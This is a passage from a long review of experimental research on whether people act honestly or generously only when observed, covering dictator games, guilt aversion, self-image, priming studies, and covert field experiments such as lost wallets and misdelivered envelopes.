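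Another approach is to vary what an observer would approve of. A person who responds to being watched should follow local custom more closely when watched, even if the custom is bad, whereas a person with a norm of their own should not. Bateson, Callow and colleagues tested this by scattering litter around the bicycle racks on some days, to suggest that littering was normal there, and clearing it away on others. If pictures of eyes make people conform, they should have increased littering on the days with litter on the ground. They did not, but the eyes had no overall effect in the experiment either, so the result is little evidence about why people behave well when watched.

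Repetition looks more promising, because a habit that depends on approval should weaken after enough rounds without any, while an internalized norm should last. In the Zurich die-roll experiments, students who took part a second time claimed high rolls more often, though at least 35% still seemed honest. The title of a paper by McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues (2018), *Experience with anonymous interactions reduces intuitive cooperation*, describes the pattern one would expect if people were unlearning a habit. But behavior would also worsen if people doubted the promise of secrecy at first and came to believe it when nothing happened to them.

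An experimenter would have to measure belief in every round to separate these explanations. If people's confidence in their anonymity stayed constant while their behavior worsened, habit would be the better explanation. No experiment discussed above combined repeated private decisions with a measure of belief at each one. Asking about secrecy repeatedly could make participants suspicious.

An experimenter could instead let people change their minds. After a dictator had sealed the envelope, the instructions could repeat that nobody will ever know and offer a chance to reopen it. A dictator who had given out of habit might take the money back, and one who held the norm would leave it there. But the offer itself hints that the experimenter expects people to reopen the envelope.

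## Anticipated guilt and imagined audiences

A dictator who is certain that nobody will ever know, and who turns down a second chance to take the money back, must have some reason for giving other than fear of being found out. In the earlier inequality, that reason falls under c, the person's own disapproval, or a, the imagined audience's disapproval. Economists have mostly studied c, either as guilt about disappointing someone or as a wish to think well of oneself. Psychologists have studied a by reminding people of someone who might judge them and seeing how they respond.

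### Guilt about letting someone down

Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007), in *Guilt in Games*, modeled people who avoid an act because they expect to feel guilty about it. In their model, a player lets someone down if that person ends up with less money than they expected before the game began. For a dictator game, the formula comes to

u = m − θ × max(0, E − x)

Here u is the dictator's overall satisfaction, m is the money the dictator keeps, x is what the recipient gets, E is what the recipient expected, and θ (theta) is the dictator's sensitivity to guilt. When θ is 1, disappointing someone by $1 feels as bad as losing $1. In games where chance or other players also affect the result, the model counts only the disappointment that the player could have prevented.

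Suppose a dictator with $10 and a θ of 1.5 faces a recipient who expects $4. Keeping everything is worth $10 − 1.5 × $4 = $4 to the dictator. Giving $4 leaves $6 and no guilt, and giving $5 leaves only $5, so the dictator gives $4. If the recipient had expected $1, the dictator would have given $1. A dictator with a θ of 0.5 gives nothing in either case, because each dollar given away removes only 50 cents' worth of guilt.

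Battigalli and Dufwenberg call this "simple guilt". It requires no observer, since the dictator feels it even if the recipient attributes the result to bad luck. "Guilt from blame", by contrast, depends on how far the other person thinks the player meant to let them down. In one of their examples, Ann and Bob can each steal from Cleo, who has $2 and expects to keep it. Suppose θ is 1.5 for both. Under simple guilt, Ann would feel $3 worth of guilt for stealing the $2, so she doesn't steal. Under guilt from blame, her guilt depends on what Cleo believes, and Cleo knows only that her money is gone. If Cleo suspects Ann and Bob equally, Ann bears only half the blame, or $1.50, and gains 50 cents by stealing.

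Simple guilt belongs in c. Guilt from blame depends on what a real person concludes, so it is closer to d, the dislike of looking dishonest to someone who can't prove it. The two envelopes without money in Hoffman and colleagues' procedure protect a dictator from blame, much as Bob protects Ann, but they don't reduce simple guilt.

Even simple guilt is an unusual kind of conscience, because it depends on what other people expect. A dictator who gives $4 to one recipient and $1 to another, because that is what each expected, has at most internalized a norm against disappointing people, not a norm of fair division.

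### Whether gifts follow expectations

Early experiments asked players what they thought others expected of them, and players who named higher amounts tended to give more. Guilt aversion could explain this, but so could the false consensus effect, people's tendency to assume that others think as they do. A dictator who plans to give half may assume that everyone considers half normal and that the recipient therefore expects it. The belief would then come from the plan and have no influence on it.

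Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Guilt Aversion* (journal publication 2010), avoided this problem by telling dictators what their recipients actually expected. In the study, 84 pairs of students played a double-blind dictator game over 120 Swedish kronor (about $15). Each recipient first guessed the average gift, with a prize for the best guess, and did not know the dictator would see it. The dictator read the guess before going behind a screen to fill the envelope.

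Recipients expected 32% of the money on average and got 24%. Guilt aversion predicts a positive correlation between what a recipient expected and what that recipient's dictator gave, but the correlation was −0.075 (p = 0.497). With 84 pairs, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.29 to 0.14, so there could be a weak positive relationship but not a strong one. Two trust games also produced correlations close to zero.

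In *Surprising Gifts*, Khalmetski, Ockenfels and Werner (2015) argued that reactions to expectations could average near zero because people react in opposite ways. Some people may enjoy exceeding expectations, and they would give more when the recipient expects less, because someone who expects little is easier to surprise. In a classroom experiment, 191 dictators divided €14 and wrote down what they would give for each of 19 levels of expectation. The researchers then paid the gift the dictator had chosen for the recipient's actual guess.

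The correlation across pairs was again close to zero (−0.017), but 53.9% of dictators varied their gifts systematically with the recipient's expectation. In random samples drawn from the same gifts, an average of only 3.7% appeared to do so. About 70% of the responsive dictators (38% of all dictators) gave more when the recipient expected more, as guilt aversion predicts, and the other 30% (16% of all dictators) gave less. Dictators' gifts correlated at 0.44 with their own estimates of what recipients expected, which suggests that false consensus had inflated the earlier results.

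However, participants who answer 19 questions that differ only in the recipient's expectation get a strong hint that the expectation should matter, so demand characteristics may have produced some of these patterns. Dictators in the Swedish experiment saw only one expectation, so they got a weaker hint.

In a second experiment, Khalmetski and colleagues varied whether recipients knew that the dictator had seen their guess. Dictators gave less when recipients did not know this and so could not tell whether a disappointing gift was deliberate. At least some of what looks like private guilt therefore depends on a real person being able to assign blame.

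Stringhi (2026), in *Guilt and Fairness*, tested guilt aversion against a dislike of unequal outcomes. If the first player trusted the second, the second could share and earn €8, or take €11 and leave the first player with nothing. Sharing gave the first player €8 in one version and €16 in the other. Taking would disappoint the first player more in the €16 version, so guilt aversion predicts more sharing there. A dislike of ending up behind predicts less, and sharing fell from 44.1% to 20.3%. Second players also guessed that first players expected less sharing in the €16 version. This would have offset much of the extra guilt, but guilt aversion doesn't obviously explain why sharing fell by half.

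Stringhi classified only one of 64 second players as behaving like a guilt-averse person, and nine as averse to inequality. In *Guilt Aversion in (New) Games*, Attanasi, Rimbaud and Villeval (2023) classified 26% of second players as guilt-averse and fewer than 5% as averse to inequality. Their players could make each decision depend on what another player expected, whereas Stringhi's had to guess what the other player expected. Guilt about not meeting others' expectations seems to affect a sizable minority when an experiment draws attention to those expectations, but seems hard to find otherwise.

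People may also keep a promise for its own sake. Khalmetski and colleagues mention Vanberg's 2008 conclusion that players who keep their word may care more about the promise than about the expectations it raised. That motive is closer to an internalized norm, because players would still have it if they learned that the other person had never believed the promise.

### Paying to keep the recipient from knowing

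If people share because of what the recipient expects or because the recipient might blame them, some should pay to keep the recipient from learning that there was anything to share. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, tested this with 40 dictators at Carnegie Mellon University. The dictators first decided how to divide $10. Before the recipients heard about the game, the experimenters unexpectedly offered each dictator the chance to take $9 and leave instead. If a dictator accepted, the recipient would get nothing and never learn of the game.

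A dictator who cares only about how much money each person gets should not accept the offer, since a selfish one could keep $10 and a generous one could keep $9 and give away the remaining dollar. Yet 11 of the 40 dictators (28%) accepted, including nine who had just decided to share.

The guilt formula can explain their choice. Suppose the recipient would expect $5. A dictator with a θ of 0.5 would keep the $10 and feel $2.50 worth of guilt, for a net value of $7.50. A dictator with a θ of 2 would give $5 and keep $5. Both do better by leaving with $9, because a recipient who has never heard of the game expects nothing.

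Dana and colleagues also considered whether dictators left to escape responsibility or the choice itself, or because they thought the experimenter expected them to accept the offer. A second study added a private game in which recipients never learned where the money came from. Any gift came with a note describing it as an additional payment for their time. These explanations apply equally to the private game, but leaving it doesn't change what the recipient knows. Only 1 of 24 dictators (4%) left the private game, compared with 9 of 21 (43%) in a repeat of the original.

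Across the two ordinary games, 17 of the 43 dictators who had decided to share took the $9 instead. A researcher who had stopped after the first decision would have counted all 43 as generous. Dana and colleagues compare taking the $9 to crossing the street to avoid a beggar. They also describe a 1973 study by Gaertner in which a caller whose accent suggested that he was African American phoned white people, apparently by mistake, and asked for help with a broken-down car. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help if they heard the request, but also more likely to hang up before he could make it.

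A quiet exit removes both the recipient's expectation and their chance to blame anyone, so the option can't show whether dictators wanted to avoid the expectation or the blame. It does show that ordinary anonymity is incomplete. As Dana and colleagues point out, an anonymous dictator, unlike Gyges with his ring of invisibility, knows that the recipient will be thinking about somebody who had money to divide.

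### Hiding the game at no cost

Koch and Normann used the double-blind procedure with 36 dictators in each of two conditions. In one condition, the strangers who received the money by post also received the instructions, so they could tell how generously someone had treated them. In the other, they received only the coins and did not know they were part of an experiment. Informing the recipients made little difference. When recipients were informed, 58% of dictators kept everything and the average gift was 10.3% of the money. When they were not, 64% kept everything and the average gift was 9.4%. Koch and Normann concluded that people who still give under these conditions have internal motives, such as concern for the recipient, guilt, or a wish to keep a good opinion of themselves.

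In *Anonymity versus Privacy in the Dictator Game*, Winking (2014) ran a larger online test with 383 dictators, who each divided $1 in steps of 5 cents. Recipients in the ordinary condition learned about the game and the amount, while those in the private condition learned nothing and received any gift as an unexplained bonus. The table compares the experiments that hid the game completely.

| Experiment | Dictators (recipient knows / does not know) | Share who gave something | Average share of the money given |
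|---|---|---|---|
| Dana and colleagues, second study | 21 / 24 | 76% / 54% | 26.7% / 17.9% |
| Koch and Normann | 36 / 36 | 42% / 36% | 10.3% / 9.4% |
| Winking | 98 / 98 | 51% / 43% | 19.3% / 13.5% |

None of these three differences in giving was significant by the usual two-sided test, but all were in the same direction. A rough pooling suggests that hiding the game reduces the share of givers by about 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 1-point rise to a 21-point fall. Koch and Normann's result alone is compatible with a fall of up to 28 points, so it doesn't show that the recipient's knowledge is irrelevant.

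Winking's other conditions help explain why so many people took the $9. In one, recipients heard about the game only if the dictator gave nothing, so a dictator could keep it secret by giving 5 cents. The share giving nothing fell from 49% to 34%, and the share giving exactly 5 cents rose from 5% to 16%. Nobody had suggested this trick to the dictators, so they were probably not just taking an option because an experimenter offered it. But when recipients heard about the game only if they received something, the share giving nothing rose only to 57%, which was not a significant change.

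Some people who keep the money apparently dislike having the recipient know, but would give up only a few cents to prevent it. A dislike this weak can lead many people to take a cheap way out and still have little effect on how many give. The dislike may matter more when one player has trusted the other. Li and Cox found in *Do I Care if You Know I Betrayed You?* that more people betrayed a trusting partner when the experiment concealed the betrayal, although the payoffs were identical.

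Koch and Normann's double-blind procedure may also have reduced giving for the recipient's sake before they hid anything from recipients. Dana and colleagues did not hide dictators' choices from the experimenter, so the 13 dictators who gave in their private game may have been thinking of the experimenter.

### Self-image as an audience of one

A dictator knows what they chose even when the recipient and the experimenter do not. The economists Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec modeled this as signaling to oneself, with each person as the audience for their own acts. They assume that people are unsure how decent they are and learn about it from what they do, much as an outside observer would.

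Suppose that a dictator would be 90% sure of being a decent person after splitting $10 evenly, but only 60% sure after keeping it all. If complete certainty would be worth $20, keeping the money lowers the value of the dictator's self-image by 0.3 × $20 = $6. That exceeds the $5 gain, so the dictator shares. Promising secrecy doesn't change this, because the dictator is the audience and always knows about the act.

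People can still deceive themselves about what an act means. If an excuse reduced the difference from 30 points to 10, the cost would drop to $2 and the dictator would keep the money. In experiments by Dana, Weber and Kuang, dictators could click a button to learn how their choice would affect the other person. Many did not click it, and they behaved less fairly than dictators who were told the consequences. People can also forget what they did. Koch and Normann open their paper with La Rochefoucauld's maxim that misdeeds "are easily forgotten when they are known only to ourselves."

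In 2015, Zachary Grossman tried to separate self-signaling, or giving in order to think well of oneself, from concern about other people's opinions. One way to do this is to make a dictator's choice count only some of the time. If it counts half the time, choosing to give $5 costs $2.50 on average, so people who want to think well of themselves should choose to give more often. Grossman found better support for concern about what others would infer than for self-signaling.

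If people learn about themselves from their own good deeds, being observed might make them behave better even after the observer leaves. Hofmeier and Strang (2023) tested this with two experiments in *Image Concerns and the Dynamics of Prosocial Behavior*. In the first, 203 people earned donations for a charity by counting zeros in tables. Some worked while another participant monitored their screens, then reported their totals to that participant in person. Everyone then decided in private how much of a €5 payment to give to the charity. In the second experiment, with 77 people, some had to announce their first donation to the whole room.

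Being observed had at most a weak effect on the first donation and no significant effect on the second. Since observation hardly changed the first donation, people could learn little about themselves from being observed. A good deed done in front of a crowd is also poor evidence of decency, both to the person who did it and to a researcher, because the person may have done it for the crowd.

A wish for a good self-image could count as internalization, since nobody else provides the reward. But a person who only wants to feel decent will take any excuse that preserves the feeling. Someone who holds the norm has a reason to click the button to find out whether the choice would hurt anyone.

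### Bringing a judge to mind

Baldwin, Carrell and Lopez (1990), in *Priming Relationship Schemas*, showed people faces too briefly for them to notice. Graduate students in psychology rated their own research ideas lower after being shown their department chair scowling than after being shown another person's approving face. In a second study, Catholic participants rated themselves lower after being shown a disapproving Pope than after being shown a disapproving stranger, but the Pope had no such effect on those who practiced their religion less.

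These results suggest that a judge matters only if the person recognizes the judge's authority. A general feeling of being watched would not produce that pattern. However, the samples were small, and the studies measured how people rated themselves rather than how they treated others.

Later attempts to change behavior with similar reminders have had mixed results. In 2007, Shariff and Norenzayan reported that people gave more in an anonymous dictator game after unscrambling sentences that contained religious words. In 2015, Gomes and McCullough found no such effect in a larger, preregistered replication.

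In *Watching eyes effect*, Lv, Shen and colleagues (2024) had students spend a minute looking at a picture of eyes or a flower, or imagining a pair of eyes staring at them or a flower in bloom. The students then divided 100 tokens. Those in the dictator role gave an average of 43.4 tokens after imagining eyes and 45.8 after imagining a flower. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 7 tokens fewer with eyes to 2 tokens more, so if imagining eyes increased giving at all, the increase was probably small.

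The pictures did seem to work, since dictators gave an average of 43.7 tokens after seeing eyes and 30.6 after seeing a flower. But only the flower group stood out, and the other three groups all gave nearly half of their tokens. Each dictator had also exchanged text messages with the recipient before deciding. That contact with a real person may have brought giving so close to an even split that an imaginary observer could raise it little further.

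Lv and colleagues cite a recent pooled analysis that found a small positive effect of eye images on generosity, in contrast to the null results described earlier. Anonymous eyes and religious words are not much like a parent or an old teacher, though. The failures make it unlikely that experimenters can easily call up an inner audience with a brief cue, but they provide little evidence about people who already have someone in mind when they arrive.

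### Whether an inner observer is a confound

If a person behaves well only because of a remembered teacher, a researcher has to decide whether that counts as internalization. On one view, the imagined teacher is a confound, and the researcher should subtract its effect before estimating how strongly the person holds the norm. On the other, people hold norms by imagining how others would judge them, so subtracting that effect would remove much of what the researcher wants to measure.

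Adam Smith gave the classic statement of the second view in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). He argued that people judge their own conduct by imagining how a fair and well-informed onlooker, the "impartial spectator", would see it. In his account, someone who grew up alone could no more judge their own character than their own face, because other people provide the mirror. In time, people come to want to deserve praise as well as receive it. They can then feel ashamed of unearned praise and stand by an act that everyone around them condemns.

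George Herbert Mead argued in *Mind, Self, and Society* (1934) that people control their conduct by responding to themselves as their community would. A child playing baseball, for example, has to know what everyone else on the field expects, and so learns to see their own moves from the whole team's point of view. Mead called the community's attitude, once a person has taken it on, the "generalized other". A person can still defy their actual community by appealing to an imagined, better one.

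The opposing view is that an inner audience influences us only because real audiences do. Dana and colleagues suggest that concern for appearances is largely automatic, like the habits described earlier. They cite the philosopher Jon Elster's observation that most people would not pick their noses in view of a passing train, even though they will never see the passengers again. They also note that adults tell children that Santa Claus knows who has been bad or good. Santa is imaginary, but adults created him and support the belief with real presents. If inner audiences generally depend on real ones in this way, they should fade once the real approval and punishment stop.

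Smith conceded part of this, writing that the spectator in the breast often needs the presence of a real one to be awakened. Kelman's distinction between identification and internalization is also compatible with both views, since someone who is honest for an old teacher's sake may stay honest only as long as the relationship matters to them.

A norm may have come from other people without still depending on them. Children learn arithmetic from teachers, but adults don't need a teacher's approval to believe that seven and five make twelve. It also matters little whether a person thinks of a rule or pictures a face. Someone who thinks "that would be stealing" and someone who pictures a grandmother's expression may be equally unwilling to steal, regardless of what anyone else now thinks.

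The better criterion is whether the imagined judge can disagree with real observers. If the judge would still condemn theft after all the person's acquaintances had come to accept it, the judge expresses the person's own standard, and that part of a belongs with c. If the judge's view would change with theirs, the person is still following the acquaintances, even in their absence. By this criterion, Smith's spectator and Mead's better community count as internalization, while the passengers on Elster's train probably don't.

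### Conduct after the audience has gone or changed its mind

The two views predict different behavior from people who know that their audience is gone for good. Attanasi and colleagues mention the guilt of someone who ignores a dead person's last wishes. Suppose a woman promised her dying father that she would give his watch to a cousin. Nobody else knows about the promise, the cousin expects nothing, and she does not believe in an afterlife. If she was motivated by her father's approval, her reluctance to keep the watch should weaken as her memory of him fades, but if she holds a norm about keeping promises, she should be as willing to hand it over after ten years as after one.

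Bereavement would be a poor test in practice. Grief can make a parent's imagined voice stronger for a time, many other judges remain, and a habit of obedience could outlast the parent. Children who stop believing in Santa Claus lose an observer without grief, but they are also getting older, and their real parents are still watching.

The two views differ more clearly in what they predict when the judge changes their mind. Suppose an employee learned from an admired mentor never to pad an expense claim, and the mentor now says that everyone does it and it is fine. An employee who depended on the mentor's approval would feel free to start, while one who held the norm would keep submitting honest claims and might think less of the mentor. This comparison only works if the mentor gives no good argument for padding claims, because a good argument could also persuade someone who holds the norm.

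Khalmetski and colleagues came close to this test by collecting 19 answers from each dictator about how a gift would change if the recipient's expectations changed. About 38% gave less when the recipient expected less. But a recipient may expect little and still believe that half would be fair, so a lower expectation is not the same as a more lenient judgment. The 22.5% whose gifts never changed were not necessarily acting on principle, because this group would include any dictator who always gave nothing.

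A direct experiment could avoid deception. Participants would name someone whose disapproval they would mind, and researchers would ask that person whether a small lie for money is acceptable. If the person said yes, the researchers would randomly decide whether to tell the participant before the participant played the mind game and took payment from an unmarked envelope. Extra claimed matches in the informed group would show how much the uninformed group's honesty depended on what they assumed the person thought. The researchers would need about 360 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in claimed matches from 30% to 40%. They would also need a third group, told that a stranger had given the same answer, because hearing that anyone approves of a lie might make it seem more normal.

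## Studies whose subjects do not know they are watched

Participants in an experiment on honesty know that somebody designed it, and many of their doubts about secrecy come from knowing this. Covert studies avoid the problem because their subjects do not know that anyone is studying or watching them, so they have no promise of anonymity to distrust and no hypothesis to guess. Researchers who test AI models on replays of real conversations want the same advantage.

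Covert research has ethical limits, because people who do not know about a study cannot consent to it. It also does not remove one source of doubt, because people who take a staged situation for real still bring to it their everyday beliefs about who might find them out.

### Casino chips at a bus stop

Winking and Mizer (2013), in *Natural-Field Dictator Game Shows No Altruistic Giving*, staged a dictator game at bus stops in Las Vegas. One confederate waited at the stop and, when a lone subject arrived, stepped away to take a phone call and turned his back. A second confederate hurried past, pretended to notice $20 in casino chips in his pocket, said he was late for the airport and offered the chips to the subject. In another version he added that the subject could "split it with that guy however you want". He then left, and the first confederate wandered back toward the subject. After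 about 30 seconds, the researchers explained the study to the subject.

The psychologist Robert Kurzban explains the choice of Las Vegas in *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* (2013). Casino chips are worth little to a traveler leaving the city, who might plausibly give them away, whereas a stranger handing out dollar bills would look suspicious.

None of the 60 subjects in these two versions shared any chips. In a third version, people at the same bus stops agreed to take part in a study and divided $20 in chips between an envelope marked "keep" and one marked "give". They had fake chips to even out the envelopes, and the researcher looked away while they decided. Most gave something. *Winking and Mizer (2013) on a Field Experiment with the Dictator Game* (2016), a blog summary, reports that almost two-thirds of dictators in laboratory games give, and that the average gift is about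 28% of the money. With zero givers out of 60, the true rate could be up to about 6%, so chance can't explain the gap.

Kurzban writes that if this method shows how much giving comes from knowing that one is in an experiment, the answer is "all of it", though he warns against making too much of one study in one population. His explanation, which is close to Orne's, is that people who travel to a laboratory and read the instructions have only one thing they can do, which is give money away, and would feel odd keeping it all and going home. He adds that anyone carrying cash could split it with a stranger in the street at any time, and that he himself hardly ever does.

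Readers soon objected that nothing identified the man at the Las Vegas bus stop as a recipient. In comments on Decision Science News' *Kurzban* (2013), Guido Biele noted that laboratory subjects learn from their instructions that the recipient also turned up for the experiment. Rory Sutherland added that a subject who wanted to share had to approach a stranger who knew nothing of the windfall, hand him money and explain why, which would be embarrassing and might look like a trick.

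I find this objection hard to get around,

 

because the versions differed in how people had to give as well as in what they knew. In the envelope version, a gift was private and took a few seconds. At the bus stop, keeping the chips was private, but giving them away meant a conversation. A shy person with generous instincts might have kept everything.

The subjects also probably did not break any norm. Few people think that someone who receives a windfall owes part of it to whoever is standing nearby. If no such norm exists, a person who keeps the chips has nothing to feel guilty about, and the result does not show how many people would follow a norm they do hold. The subjects were told they could split the chips, which brought them a little closer to an obligation, but they were not asked to.

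### A misdelivered envelope

In Stoop's *From the Lab to the Field* (2012), households in the Dutch city of Tilburg found a transparent envelope in their mailbox, addressed to a person on another street. It visibly held two €5 notes and a card from Tilburg University thanking that person for volunteering, so the money clearly belonged to someone else. To make the mistake believable, Stoop first mailed each envelope to the volunteer so that it had a genuine postmark, then collected it and delivered it to the wrong address the same afternoon. Every household that received an envelope had the same house number as the volunteer, 27.

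Stoop matched the covert version with three versions in which people knew about the study. Participants took an envelope at random from a pile, read that the researchers could count the returned envelopes but not link any to a person, and decided whether to send theirs on. As in the covert version, they had to mail or deliver it themselves, and nobody paid them for taking part.

| Who decided | Where | Aware of the study? | Returned with money, out of 40 |
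|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Laboratory | Yes | 23 |
| Townspeople | Laboratory | Yes | 17 |
| Townspeople | At home | Yes | 16 |
| Townspeople | At home | No | 20 |

The last two rows differ mainly in awareness. Unaware households returned 20 of 40 envelopes, and aware households returned 16 of 40. Stoop concluded that scrutiny by an experimenter had no effect. But with groups this small, the 95% interval for the 10-point difference runs from about 12 points fewer returns among unaware households to 32 points more. A comparison of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least around 30 points. Stoop calculated that confirming a gap of about five points would take 1,296 people in each group.

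Even a true difference of zero could hide two effects that cancel out. The aware participants had a written assurance that nobody could trace their envelope, but they knew that researchers were interested in what they did. The unaware households did not know they were being studied, but they had no such assurance. The university presumably had a list of volunteers, and a volunteer might ask where the card was. If a householder would find exposure as bad as losing €200, a 6% chance of it outweighs a gain of €10.

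Unaware households returned 20 envelopes, 11 of them by hand. Some of the people who delivered them may have just left the envelope in the volunteer's mailbox, but others may have hoped to be thanked. Even when subjects don't know an experimenter is watching, the person they help can still be an audience.

### Why the two results differ

The studies seem to conflict only if both measure a general willingness to be generous. The money in Tilburg belonged to someone else, whereas the Las Vegas subjects had been given theirs. The Tilburg envelope also showed the name and address of the person who would lose the money, which served as an implicit request to return it. Stoop suggests that ownership and the effort of returning the envelope may matter more than scrutiny, and that people may think harder about a selfish act when they can see exactly what someone else loses by it.

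The possible observers differed too. At the bus stop, the giver had gone and the other man had his back turned, so nobody was likely to complain, but the misdelivered envelope had an intended recipient who might notice it was missing. The higher rate of good behavior in Tilburg could therefore come from a stronger norm, a higher perceived chance of detection, or both.

In *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior in a field experiment*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021) used a better way to separate theft from inattention. They misdelivered envelopes to 180 rich and 180 poor Dutch households. Each envelope held a postcard from a grandfather to his grandson and either a banknote or a bank-transfer card that only the grandson could cash, so a household had nothing to gain by keeping the card.

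| Households | Returned the card | Returned the cash | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 85.6% | 76.7% | 8.9 points |
| Poor | 47.8% | 27.8% | 20.0 points |

Over half of the poor households failed to send on an envelope that was worthless to them, so most of their missing cash envelopes were probably not thefts. Only the 20-point difference suggests that the money tempted them. Across rich and poor households, 52% of the cash envelopes came back, close to the half in Stoop's first study. Reading that figure as the share of people with an internalized norm against theft would mean counting a lot of unopened mail as dishonesty.

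Among poor households, the return rate also fell by about 8 percentage points with each week since the last payday, while rich households showed no such trend. Poor people's sense of right and wrong presumably stayed the same through the month, but a €20 note is worth more to someone who is running out of money, so the temptation to keep it may outweigh the norm by the fourth week even if it didn't in the first.

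Andreoni and colleagues also repeated the main analysis with people who lived alone, in case family members had served as an audience. The rich were still more likely to return the envelopes. *The Misaddressed Letter Experiment* (Leigh and Leigh, 2018) likewise found that more incorrectly addressed letters came back from affluent neighborhoods, with about half returned overall.

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez had participants play seven games, including dictator and trust games, and covertly observed the same people outside the laboratory on another day. As the participants left the laboratory that day, they encountered one of five staged situations in which they could give money or help someone. Their choices in the games poorly explained both what they did outside and what they said they had done in the past. The participants may not have been fully unaware of being watched, since they had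 just left an experiment. If they believed the situations were real, conduct in a game is a weak guide to how the same person will act when a different norm applies.

### Lost wallets and the fear of being caught

*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) is the largest covert study of honesty. Research assistants handed in 17,303 wallets at banks, hotels, museums, post offices and public offices in 355 cities across 40 countries. Each time, the assistant gave the wallet to an employee at the counter, claimed to have found it around the corner, asked the employee to take care of it, and left. The wallets were transparent card cases with a key, a grocery list and business cards showing the owner's email address. Some also held the equivalent of $13.45. The researchers counted how many employees emailed the owner within 100 days.

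Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, where the researchers also tested a larger sum of $94.15, reporting rose from 46% with no money to 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger one. A sample of 299 Americans had instead predicted that reporting would fall from 73% to 55% as the money increased, and 279 leading academic economists had predicted a small fall for the larger sum.

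Fear might explain why employees were more likely to report wallets with more money in them. An employee might think that the owner of $94 would come looking for it, or that the law would take its loss more seriously. But Cohn and colleagues found that the effect was not explained by security cameras in the building, other people being present at the handover, or differences in lost-property laws among American states. In surveys, people did not expect a bigger reward for returning more money, and an audit of some of the reported wallets found that over 98% of the cash was still there.

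These checks make it unlikely that fear of punishment explains why money raised reporting. They are weaker evidence of how much fear contributed to the overall reporting rate. The researchers did not assign cameras to buildings at random, and a camera is only one way to be found out. The person who handed over the wallet knew which counter it had gone to and could come back. Employees who kept the cash also risked their jobs, so L could be large even where p was small.

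Cohn and colleagues' explanation has two parts. Employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with money if it also contained a key, which is useful to the owner and worthless to anyone else. This suggests concern for the owner. The second part is theft aversion, the discomfort of coming to see oneself as a thief. People in a survey said that not returning a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money, while the key made no reliable difference. Theft aversion is part of c, so c can grow with g, and a larger temptation is not always a more demanding test. But the survey asked people to imagine finding a wallet, and their answers may not reflect what motivated the employees.

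Ethics Unwrapped, an educational site at the University of Texas, suggests that conformity played a part. The finders in a 1948 study were alone, whereas the employees had just watched someone hand in a wallet, which could have reminded them what an honest person does. This would not explain why they reported wallets containing more money more often, unless handing in a full wallet sets a more impressive example than handing in an empty one.

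### The dispute over the Chinese results

China had the lowest reporting rate of the 40 countries, and critics there argued that an unanswered email is a poor measure of dishonesty. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in China and also recorded whether they could recover the wallets. According to NetEase's *中国人诚信度排名垫底?*, a Chinese news report on the dispute, they used 500 sites in ten cities. Only 27.4% of the owners received an email, but the team recovered 77.8% of the wallets. Many employees had evidently put the wallet aside and waited for someone to collect it.

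An employee who doesn't send an email can keep the wallet without facing anyone, but keeping it when somebody comes back and asks for it means lying to that person's face. The recovery rate is therefore a better measure than the email rate of whether employees looked after the wallet, but a worse measure of what they do when they think nobody will check.

The wallets' contents partly address this problem. In *Additional Details for “A Closer Look at Civic Honesty in Collectivist Cultures”*, Tannenbaum, Maréchal and Cohn, three of the original authors, reanalyzed the Chinese data. Of the recovered wallets that had held money, 13% were missing some or all of it when the employee had not emailed, compared with 5% when the employee had. That difference is suggestive at best (p = 0.07). Most employees who returned a wallet without having emailed also returned the cash.

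Yang and colleagues also reported that wallets were more likely to be recovered in more collectivist provinces. Tannenbaum and colleagues traced this result to an error. The regression included a separate term for each city and a measure of collectivism that was the same for everyone in a city, so the two carried overlapping information. Switching the baseline city, which should have made no difference, changed the estimated effect of collectivism from significantly positive to significantly negative. Without the city terms, the relationship was no longer significant.

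The Chinese team replied that it had measured collectivism by province rather than city, so the overlap was unlikely to be perfect. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *A bizarre failure in the review process at PNAS* (2024), says this is wrong because a province-level measure is still constant within each city. He adds that the team could not call its study small and underpowered in the reply and still claim that its findings "reveal" cultural differences. The criticism does not affect the simpler finding that far more wallets came back than emails arrived.

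In *Randomized studies in China*, Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025) dropped off 660 wallets containing no money in Beijing and Shanghai. Each had a code that opened a page on WeChat, the messaging app most people in China use. The reporting rate was 59.3%, compared with 7% for moneyless wallets in the original Chinese data, though the researchers warn against a direct comparison because the designs differed.

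Hung and colleagues also found that people suspected a scam. In online discussions, some worried that the owner of a lost wallet would claim that it had held a large sum and accuse the finder of taking it. When online participants were told that contacting the owner was safe, they became less willing to do so, perhaps because the assurance made them think of the danger. The subjects of the covert study did not suspect the experimenter, but they did suspect the wallet's owner. This suspicion discourages people from contacting the owner, so it makes them look less honest than they are.

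### Children left alone with a temptation

Psychologists have secretly watched children for about a century. In *Studies in Deceit*, Hartshorne and May (1928) gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal that seemed safe. In one method, the researchers collected a test, secretly recorded the answers, and returned the papers with a key so that the children could mark their own. They then checked the papers against the record for improved answers. In another, children had to put pencil marks inside small circles with their eyes shut. The researchers identified those who had peeked by scores too high to be plausible without looking.

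Children who cheated in one setting often didn't in another, and the correlations between different kinds of test were low. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is mostly a set of habits tied to particular situations. Roger Burton's 1963 reanalysis found more consistency than they had allowed for. Differences in perceived risk could also explain why children cheated in some settings and not others. A child whose conscience was the same everywhere could alter a spelling test at a quiet desk but refuse to peek in a room where the teacher might turn around. Cheating was almost certain to be detected in all the tests, but the researchers did not know how likely each child thought detection was.

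Later experimenters used a forbidden toy. Lewis, Stanger and Sullivan (1989), in *Deception in 3-Year-Olds*, told 33 children not to look at a toy behind them, left the room and watched through a one-way mirror. Twenty-nine of the children peeked. When asked afterward, 11 of them admitted it, 11 denied it and seven gave no answer. A denial suggests the child thought the adult didn't know. An admission is harder to interpret, because the child may have been honest or may have assumed the adult already knew.

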